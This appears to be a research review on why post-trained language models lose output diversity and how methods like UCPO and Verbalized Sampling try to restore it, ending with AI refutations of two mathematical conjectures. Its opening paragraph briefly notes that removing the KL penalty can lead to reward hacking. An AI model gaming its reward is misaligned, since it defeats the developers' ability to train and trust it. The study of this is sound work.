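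Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that simply removing the penalty can lead to reward hacking or lower pass@1 on mathematics problems. They keep the penalty but change the distribution it pulls the model towards, multiplying the reference probabilities by a function that favours less explored answers. One version gives extra weight at points where the model spreads its probability over many continuations, since these often mark a choice between lines of reasoning. They report higher pass@1 and pass@256 on three sets of competition problems, with each of three training algorithms.

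### Rewarding rare solutions and rare methods

Later methods have extended rewards for rarity to mathematics problems with a known final answer. The check on these problems is weaker than Lean's, because a program can confirm the answer but not the reasoning.

Lochab and colleagues aim for a model that gives all correct solutions equal probability. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), keeps the total reinforcement for correct solutions the same as in GRPO, which divides it equally among the sampled correct solutions. UCPO combines that equal share with one inversely proportional to the solution's probability. Suppose there are two correct solutions, one nine times as likely as the other. If the two kinds of share count equally, the rarer solution gets 70% of the reinforcement and the more common one gets 30%.

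They tested UCPO on three models and five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO improved pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Pass@1 fell by two points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the others. Correct solutions to the same problem also had more distinct equations. However, two of the five problem sets contain only 30 problems each and count as much in the average as the larger ones. The largest gain on one set, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, amounts to four problems. Other methods for preserving diversity sometimes did nearly as well, such as one that adds a bonus for uncertainty,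 which reached 83.1% at pass@64 with the 7B DeepSeek model. Lochab and colleagues did not include the untrained models, so the comparison does not show whether UCPO surpassed them.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, reward rare methods, since a solution may be improbable only because of its wording. For each problem, the model being trained writes eight solutions, and a larger language model groups them by overall approach. Two solutions that use the quadratic formula should go in the same group even if their algebra looks different, and a solution by factoring should go in another. Training then divides each solution's GRPO advantage by the size of its group, or by a power of that size for a milder effect. If five correct solutions use the quadratic formula and one uses factoring, dividing by group size gives the factoring solution as much weight as the other five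 combined.

The same rule applies to wrong solutions, whose advantages are negative. A failed attempt by a rare method receives its full penalty, while five failed attempts by a common method split the equivalent of one. The rule therefore rewards a rare method more per attempt when it succeeds, but also penalises it more when it fails, even if the method could have worked on another attempt.

Hu and colleagues summarise results by averaging pass@k over all k from 1 to a maximum K. The table shows this average for Qwen2.5-7B with K = 256. "Exam mathematics" means the text-only mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects.

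| Training | AIME | Exam mathematics | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.322 | 0.682 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.686 |
| Rewarding rare methods | 0.335 | 0.291 | 0.347 | 0.690 |

Ordinary GRPO reduced the average in three of the four subjects. Rewarding rare methods raised the average above the original model's in three subjects and matched it on the exam mathematics. With K at 64, rewarding rare methods scored highest in all four.

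A model can achieve higher pass@k without using a wider range of methods, so Hu and colleagues also collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and checked how many distinct methods each model used in 32 attempts. The newly trained model used more of the human methods than the original on 4 problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the original found two. This is direct but limited evidence of greater variety, and because the check didn't include the model trained with ordinary GRPO, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding rare methods.

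### Does training add abilities or only sharpen them?

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared a range of trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues hypothesised that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning, and that training only makes some easier to sample while losing others. Researchers often call this sharpening.

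In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that pass@K gives base models credit for lucky answers. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including it. Base models do better than random guessing, and they can reach a correct number through faulty or incomplete reasoning. Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. They use a language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every K tested, up to 1,024.

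They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. The average reward is then 0.41, and the average GRPO advantage is about +1.0 for sound reasoning and −0.4 for unsound reasoning, so training should make sound reasoning more common. This result is an average over all sound attempts, and some rare lines of sound reasoning may not become more likely, so it is compatible with rank bias.

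Lucky answers cannot explain the losses in theorem proving, because Lean checks the proof itself and rejects any proof with a faulty step. In experiments by He and colleagues, the model trained with GRPO still did worse than the original model when both were given many attempts. Lucky answers may account for much of the base models' advantage on problems that ask only for a number, as Wen and colleagues argue, but training can also cause a real loss of rare solutions.

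Later experiments found the same loss but also ways to avoid it. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, and it fell below its base model at pass@256 on two of three sets of problems. Their test did not check the reasoning, so correct answers reached by luck may have contributed. They then divided the advantages of correct answers by ten and left those of wrong answers unchanged. This version beat ordinary GRPO and matched the base model at pass@256, but the change sometimes made training unstable. Penalising mistakes takes probability from wrong answers without concentrating it on the correct ones that the model happened to sample. Multiplying the advantages of correct answers by ten instead quickly reduced variety and, with many attempts, gave worse results than the other versions on two of the sets.

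Other results conflict with the sharpening hypothesis. Wen and colleagues cite one group that found statistically significant gains in pass@K for K up to 1,024, and another that saw new reasoning patterns emerge after training, although pass@K fell. The second group suggested that earlier experiments may have stopped too soon for real exploration to begin. The proof experiment went through its theorems only once, and the main comparisons here used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish a limit on what larger models or much longer training can discover.

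The hypothesis is also hard to test in its literal form, because a base model gives almost every possible proof some probability. Lee and colleagues instead count a correct answer as available only if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold. By that standard, training that raises a proof's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred has made a new proof available.

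## Creative writing: raters who prefer the familiar

Lean can check whether a rare proof is valid, but no program can judge whether a rare story is good. Developers who want a language model to write well usually rely on preference data, in which raters score responses or choose between them. If raters favour familiar text for its own sake, training on this data unintentionally penalises stories to which the base model assigns low probability.

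### Estimating the raters' bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They expected it from research in psychology, which suggests that people like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward for a response y as

r(y) = q(y) + α · log p₀(y) + noise

where q(y) is the response's true quality, p₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally good responses tends to get the higher rating.

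*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper compares 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, testing whether the more probable response was rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM-4.5, both with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's predicted chance of being rated the more helpful of its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more probable than the other response than when it was one standard deviation less probable.

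However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear explanation may be both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one, and this method would count the difference as bias. The ratings also measure helpfulness, which differs from literary merit.

In a second test, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets, so this tendency is not limited to human raters. The test did not control for quality, so part of the agreement may be because better responses are often more probable.

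### From a small bonus to a narrow model

Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

because the bonus contributes a factor of p₀(y)^(α/β). Any positive α makes the power greater than one, so training widens the gap between two equally good stories instead of preserving it.

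If α equals β, the power is two, and odds of 10 to 1 between equally good stories become 100 to 1. If β is half of α, the power is three and the odds become 1,000 to 1. The effect adds up when there are many alternatives. If one stock story has a probability of 10% and ninety equally good stories have 1% each, a power of two raises the stock story's probability to about 53%.

A rare story can still win by being better, but the bias increases how much better it must be. To match a story ten times as probable, it needs a quality advantage of (α + β) · ln 10. Without the bias, a developer could reduce this requirement almost to zero by weakening the KL penalty, but the bias keeps it from falling below α · ln 10, or about 2.3α, because the preference for typical text is part of the reward itself.

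The published α does not directly give the strength of this effect, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of T tokens, the power is therefore 1 + α/(βT). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, it is about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 1.01 for a 500-token story, whereas using α directly would give 6.7 for both. The smaller powers can still matter, because whole stories differ greatly in probability. If two stories of equal length differ by 0.2 in average log-probability per token, the bonus roughly triples the probability of the more typical one relative to the other.

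### Asking for several responses at once

The proposed remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A collapsed model returns its most likely output, which for an ordinary request is one particular joke. When the user asks for five, the most likely output is a list, and a typical list contains different jokes. Zhang and colleagues proved that the stated probabilities, if accurate, could in principle reproduce the base model's whole distribution.

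They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, taking 30 responses to each prompt. The table gives averages across models. Diversity is the average difference in meaning between responses, on a scale from 0 to 100, and quality is a score from another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task and measure | One response per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
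| Poems, diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories, diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but most of the gain came from asking for a list, which alone accounts for 59% of the improvement on stories and 89% on jokes. Quality fell by nearly three points on stories and by about one point on the other tasks.

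A variant that asks the model to reason before answering raised the average scores for poems to 25.8 for diversity and 64.7 for quality. Results differed widely between models. The variant more than doubled the diversity of poems from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, but Gemini's quality score rose from 65.6 to 73.4 while GPT-4.1's fell from 68.6 to 60.5.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, human raters judged only how different the responses were, not their quality. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), Verbalized Sampling raised the average from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. The paper advertises a 25.7% gain in human evaluation scores, which matches the result for poems and is therefore a gain in variety.

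Later work questions whether the stated probabilities add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions that have many. In up to 100 answers, GPT-4o found 92.8% of the full set with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model found 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

The idea that a model has learned more variety than its answers show has better support. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, although it gave the correct split when asked to describe the distribution. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest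 why asking for a list can produce alternatives that repeated single requests do not.

### How repetitive the writing is

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave each of four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, most of which recurred in the output of all four models. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%. These requests left the content of the story to the model, but Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

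A larger study, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), covered 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. It measured how often two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a first name. The average was 7.3%, about the rate expected if the model picked every name at random from a list of 14.

Banning the most overused names made the models concentrate on new ones, and it more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries. The successful method had the model write the story with placeholders, then propose several sets of names with stated probabilities. This alone cut the collision rate by 89% on average. When the system also tracked and avoided names it had already used, the rate fell to 0.4%, equivalent to drawing names at random from a list of 250. Most of the names stayed about as natural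 as before, but changing the names may still leave the story the same.

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected more than 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. They measured the share of distinct content words that two poems of the same form and topic had in common. Haiku overlapped the most, at 15.9%, and couplets the least, at 8.2%. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral family opened 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush".

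Even by the strictest count, each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of its rhymes. In a collection of published human poems, the top 1% made up 12%. Part of the gap comes from the difference in size, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems and the top 1% of a smaller set of rhymes contains fewer pairs.

The Divergent Association Task, a word-association test, measures variety within one response, while the studies of names and poems measure it across many. A person or model names ten words that are as unrelated as possible, and the score is the average distance in meaning between the first seven valid ones. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models and compared them with 9,297 people. With ordinary prompting techniques, the models averaged around the 88th percentile. Amplifying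 the network weights that matter more for creative prompts than for plain ones raised the average to the 94th. A high score does not rule out mode collapse, because a model could return the same ten unrelated words every time.

### Causes other than raters' taste

The lighthouse stories are hard to explain as a simple exaggeration of the base model's preferences. In the web fiction used to train OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, "Elias" occurs 4 times per million words and "Elara" about once. In the generated stories, they occur 2,428 and 1,221 times per million words. This suggests that the names came from somewhere else, but it doesn't rule out typicality bias, because a word's overall frequency is not the same as its probability after the request "Write a story".

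Hamilton and Mimno looked for the 11 words in OLMo 3's post-training data, the examples and preferences used to turn a base model into an assistant. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories contained any of them. Those stories made up 3.0% of the stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, where a model learns to imitate example responses, 8.0% in the data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training to avoid both leaves lighthouse stories as a safe choice. Retraining the model without the 3,053 stories would test whether they are the cause.

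In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety several versions of OLMo 3 lost at each stage of training, across 15 tasks. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and only 4% more in DPO. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% in fine-tuning and then 23% in DPO. They attribute the difference mainly to the data, since the reasoning version had learned from the outputs of just two other models. But the direct version's training started from the fine-tuned reasoning version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Models trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of its variety on average.

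*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes more of the loss of variety to DPO. Liu sampled ten answers to each factual question and checked whether all ten meant the same thing. They did on none of the questions for one base model, on 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and on 4.0% after DPO. A different training recipe that also included DPO gave only 0.5%. Typicality bias would lead to a loss of variety at the DPO stage, but DPO can also reduce variety for other reasons, and these tests do not separate the causes.

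Supervised fine-tuning doesn't involve choosing between two responses, so repetition that begins there needs an explanation other than raters' preferences. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten jokes from a model after ordinary fine-tuning, seven of which are versions of the same two. Jang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, whose published training process included no reinforcement learning from human feedback, was also worse than its base model at following a stated distribution.

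Fine-tuning can also restore variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers from the same model matched, relative to two human answers. For three of four models, survey answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's. On programming tasks, they compared the similarity of programs instead, and the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Training on more human examples moved the ratios towards one from both directions. They did not test fiction, but the result suggests that narrow data does more harm than fine-tuning itself.

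### Different is not the same as better

Post-training seems to make stories much better but more alike. In the creative writing test by Karouzos and colleagues, the number of effectively distinct stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the fully trained ones. Yet a language model judge chose the fully trained models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The models that had only reinforcement learning kept almost all the variety and won about half the time.

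Some of the lost variety was therefore probably bad writing. Karouzos and colleagues measured this on tasks with checkable answers by looking only at correct responses. About 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. Nobody can make the same calculation for stories without first deciding which ones are good.

The judge may also share the raters' bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and that they favour typical AI style over less predictable human writing. A 97% win rate may therefore overstate the improvement, and the small drops in quality under Verbalized Sampling may partly reflect this preference. The same paper warns that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so it would also be wrong to assume that the judge is undervaluing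 good work.

Schapiro and colleagues come closest to testing quality with human raters. They recruited 720 people to rate unusual uses for everyday objects and ideas for game-show challenges, without telling them which came from an altered model. Averaged over the six models, the method raised the originality of the object uses by 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, but made them less useful. For the game-show challenges, originality rose by 0.40 and overall creativity by 0.24. People can therefore find a less typical response more creative but less practical. However, these were short ideas, and a story does not have to be useful in the same way.

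Readers may disagree about which stories are better. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated each of 100 responses. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.232 for craft and 0.036 for originality. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take about 8 raters per response for craft and more than 60 for originality, according to a standard formula for averaging ratings.

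The evidence for lost variety is therefore much firmer than the evidence for lost quality. Readers in these experiments did not compare a model's rare stories with its common ones, a comparison needed to show that training discards superior work. A direct test would draw many stories from a base model and collect blind ratings from enough readers. It would then check whether post-training makes the highest-rated stories less likely, and whether the unusual ones among them lose more probability.

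### Rewarding novelty and quality together

Some developers try to correct the bias by changing what training rewards. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe Diverse Preference Optimization as selecting preference pairs by rarity as well as quality, so that the model learns to favour good responses it seldom gives. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), Creative Preference Optimization rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

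Another approach multiplies a quality score by a measure of how much a response differs from the others in its group. This gives low scores to both nonsense, whose quality is near zero, and polished copies, whose difference is near zero. But the product can still be higher for the worse of two stories. A story with a quality of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 scores 0.18, while one with a quality of 0.6 and a difference of 0.5 scores 0.30.

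In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) point out a further problem. Rewarding a surprising story makes that story more likely next time, so it stops being surprising. They therefore leave the model that writes the responses unchanged and train a second model to write short advice for each prompt. They reward the second model when its advice leads to responses that are good, different from one another and different from what the first model would write without the advice.

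They drew 64 responses to each prompt and counted those that were novel, of high quality and distinct in meaning. Their method averaged 22.8 such responses, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that reward the responses directly. The advice also helped four larger models that were not used in the training, increasing the number of distinct responses by a factor of 4.5 to 10 and measured quality by 0.5% to 4.6%.

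The quality score used in training comes from a reward model, which may have learned to prefer typical text. The score also levels off above a threshold, so an exceptional story earns hardly more than a good one that is equally unusual. Any response that passes the quality threshold also adds just one to the count, however good it is. A higher count means that a model can write more acceptable stories of different kinds, but its best story may be no better.

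## Two refuted conjectures: answers that experts did not expect

Mathematics is a good place to study answers that are rare because experts thought them unlikely. Readers may never agree on which of two stories is better, but a proof is valid or invalid whatever anyone expected. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI refuted a conjecture about points in the plane that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had built hundreds of other results. Specialists had widely believed both statements.

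### Pairs of points at distance one

Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. In a square grid with one-unit spacing, nearly every point has four others at distance one. Each pair contains two points, so there are about 2n pairs.

Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. A move of 3 steps across and 4 up covers a distance of 5 steps, as does a move of 5 steps straight across. There are 12 such moves, counting every direction. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, nearly every point in a large grid has 12 partners at distance one. Some other distances allow more moves.

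| Squared length of the move | Prime factors | Moves of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5, 13, 17, 29 | 64 |

The doubling is easiest to see with complex numbers. The number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, represents a move of a across and b up. In this form, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), and every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 splits into two factors this way. Multiplying one factor from each prime gives a move, so each further prime doubles the number of choices. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both have a squared length of 65.

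Each additional prime p also makes the moves longer, so the grid needs about p times as many points to hold them. A prime near 1,000 doubles the number of partners but requires about 1,000 times as many points, so the number of partners grows as n^0.1. A prime near a million gives only n^0.05. The small primes are soon used up, so the exponent falls towards zero as the grid grows.

Erdős conjectured that for any fixed power of n, even n^0.001, the average number of partners per point falls below it in every arrangement of n points once n is large enough. The best proven limit, a constant times n^(1/3), is much higher and dates from 1984, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues recount in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026). Their paper, by nine mathematicians, contains a simplified version of OpenAI's disproof and each author's remarks on it.

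### The same prime in a larger grid

OpenAI's model kept Erdős's idea but replaced his grid with one built from a larger number field. A number field is the system of numbers we get by extending the ordinary fractions with the solutions of a polynomial equation. Adding i gives the numbers that describe Erdős's grid. Adding further solutions gives a system whose whole numbers form a grid in more than two dimensions. A grid in 2f dimensions has f natural projections onto a plane, like shadows on a wall, and the points in one of these projections can serve as the set of points.

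In the fields used here, a number whose shadow has length one in one projection has a shadow of length one in all f projections. Adding such a number to a point therefore moves it only a short distance in the large grid. A bounded region of the grid contains many pairs of points that differ by such a number, and the shadows of the two points in each pair are exactly one unit apart.

Erdős had to keep adding larger primes, but the new construction can use one prime throughout. The prime 101 splits into one pair of factors in Erdős's system but into f pairs in a suitable field with 2f dimensions, and each pair offers a separate choice. Suppose that raising f by one doubles the number of partners and multiplies the number of points, n, by 1,000. The number of partners then grows roughly in proportion to n^0.1, however large f becomes.

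Two kinds of loss could cancel this gain. Some combinations of factors do not correspond to a usable number, though the class number limits how many fail. The grid also becomes sparser as dimensions are added, at a rate that depends on the field's discriminant. However, Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of fields, called towers, in which the discriminant makes the grid sparser by only a constant factor per dimension. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna later proved that chosen primes can keep splitting at every level of such a tower.

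Alon and colleagues give an example using the prime 101. Because factors may repeat, there are about 7.6 × 10^17 choices per pair. The class number reduces this by a factor of at most 2.6 × 10^11 per pair, leaving about 2.9 million, just enough to outweigh the sparseness of the grid. The number of partners grows in proportion to n raised to about 6 × 10^−38. Doubling the number of partners requires 2^(1.6 × 10^37) times as many points, but any fixed positive power is enough to refute the conjecture. Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, raised the power to 0.014. At that rate, 10^100 times as many points gives about 26 times as many partners.

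### Why mathematicians had not found it

Alon thinks it is fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But Erdős consistently said he believed the conjecture, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks most people therefore tried to prove it.

Bloom lists four conditions for finding the counterexample. A good mathematician had to spend significant time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, think other number fields were worth exploring at length, and know class field theory, the branch of number theory behind the towers. If one specialist in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

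Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the conjecture but never considered trying to disprove it. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved a related conjecture that would follow from this one, so he assumed someone would eventually prove this one too. In the remarks, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is one of two possible hints, so it would normally count as one bit. Gowers argues that it was worth more here because it contradicted what experts believed. By the standard formula, learning something to which one gave probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits, so the hint was worth about 4.3 bits to an expert who gave a counterexample a 5% chance.

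Experts did not expect counterexamples, so hardly anyone searched for one, much as AlphaGo's search may never visit a move with a very low prior. Their expectations therefore acted as a typicality penalty on producing answers rather than on judging them, since no referee rejected a correct counterexample for looking implausible.

Mathematicians faced other obstacles besides their belief in the conjecture. Sawin points out that the most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and let the distances grow. This gives exactly Erdős's growth rate whichever field one picks, so there seemed to be no reason to try a sequence of fields. KataGo's designers described a similar problem in Go, where the search can drop a good but unusual move after a poor first evaluation. Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample using families of fields whose number of dimensions stayed bounded,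 but made no progress. Tsimerman also thought of letting the number of dimensions increase, but that approach is hard to think through and often fails.

Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, puts more weight on the lack of searching. Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise, assembled a month earlier to look for a counterexample, would have found one if it had searched for as long as the nine later spent on the model's solution. But without the model's claim, nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Wood is also judging in hindsight, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Moreover, the imagined group would already have been told to look for a counterexample, which is the hint that Gowers values so highly.

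"The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming," Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The towers, the splitting primes and a similar counting argument were all already in the literature. Arul Shankar nevertheless calls the proof extremely ingenious, and Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Bloom was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample. He notes that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed new geometric tools, and that the counterexample provides none.

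A problem's reputation for difficulty can discourage people from looking for a solution, just as believing the answer is already known can. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

Ignoring a long shot can still be sensible. Suppose a specialist thinks a counterexample has a 5% chance of existing, and that a year's search would have a 20% chance of finding it if it does. A year of work then has a 1% chance of success, which few people could justify. If a model can make the same attempt at a hundredth of the cost, it needs only a 0.01% chance to give the same return per dollar. Gowers makes a similar argument without giving figures. He says AI has less need to manage its time, so it can try hard to prove statements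 that seem unlikely to be true.

### A hypothesis about three-part rules

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the problem 3-SAT, which can be described with n switches, each on or off, and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems, from chip design to scheduling, can be translated into this form.

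With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings. Researchers had found methods much faster than trying them all, and the best took roughly 1.31^n steps for n switches, or about 5 × 10^11 for 100. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest inputs. If they are right, researchers might keep lowering the 1.31 but could not bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

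Belief in the hypothesis rested largely on what known methods could do. In the lecture notes *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) tell students to learn the known techniques for solving such problems faster in order to understand why people believe it. The performance of known techniques is a reasonable basis for belief but weak evidence about techniques nobody has tried.

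OpenAI's algorithm takes at most a polynomial factor times

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps, where O allows for a constant multiplier, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. The exponent per switch shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can hold. It shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the log log term, halving the exponent per switch means raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand switches to a trillion.

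Both companies' algorithms count all the settings that satisfy every rule, rather than finding just one. Counting lets them work on a problem in pieces. Suppose 60 switches form two groups of 25 that share no rules, plus 10 switches that appear in rules with both groups. For each of the 1,024 settings of those 10, an algorithm can count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the two counts. This takes about 2^36 steps instead of 2^60, or about 17 million times fewer. The hardest formulas do not split so neatly, because their rules connect every part with many others.

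The new method uses recursion, which solves a large problem through smaller ones of the same kind. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes the problem as a network in which edges carry bits between nodes. Each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes the method can handle and cuts the exponent per bit by a constant factor. Squaring the size doubles its logarithm, so a saving proportional to √log n corresponds to a cut of about 29% per level. These small savings can accumulate over any number of levels, and a hypothesis about all sizes fails if the total saving eventually exceeds every bound.

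The saving matters only for problems far too large for any computer. *Lowered crossover points* calculates that no algorithm of this type beats the best older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables (switches). Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the OpenAI algorithm that achieves the bound above tries every setting whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (rules). The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Researchers therefore could not have learned from practical experience with 3-SAT programs that the hypothesis was false, and had only theoretical attempts to guide them.

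The refutation also left many related beliefs intact. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm. Fortnow notes that those conclusions may still be true, although the hypothesis can no longer support them. The new algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe an initial shock and then propose relying on a weaker hypothesis from 1990. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithm is far too slow to contradict this weaker hypothesis.

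### How the refutation won acceptance

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture was easy for specialists to check. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to examine it, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang notes that the simplified argument takes only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was much harder to read. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT, a co-author of the 2024 lecture notes, to lead the effort to understand, verify and release the result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. 许 (2026) reported in the newspaper China Science Daily (*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*) that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo said that the first version they received was completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before releasing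 everything. They also planned a fully human-readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027.

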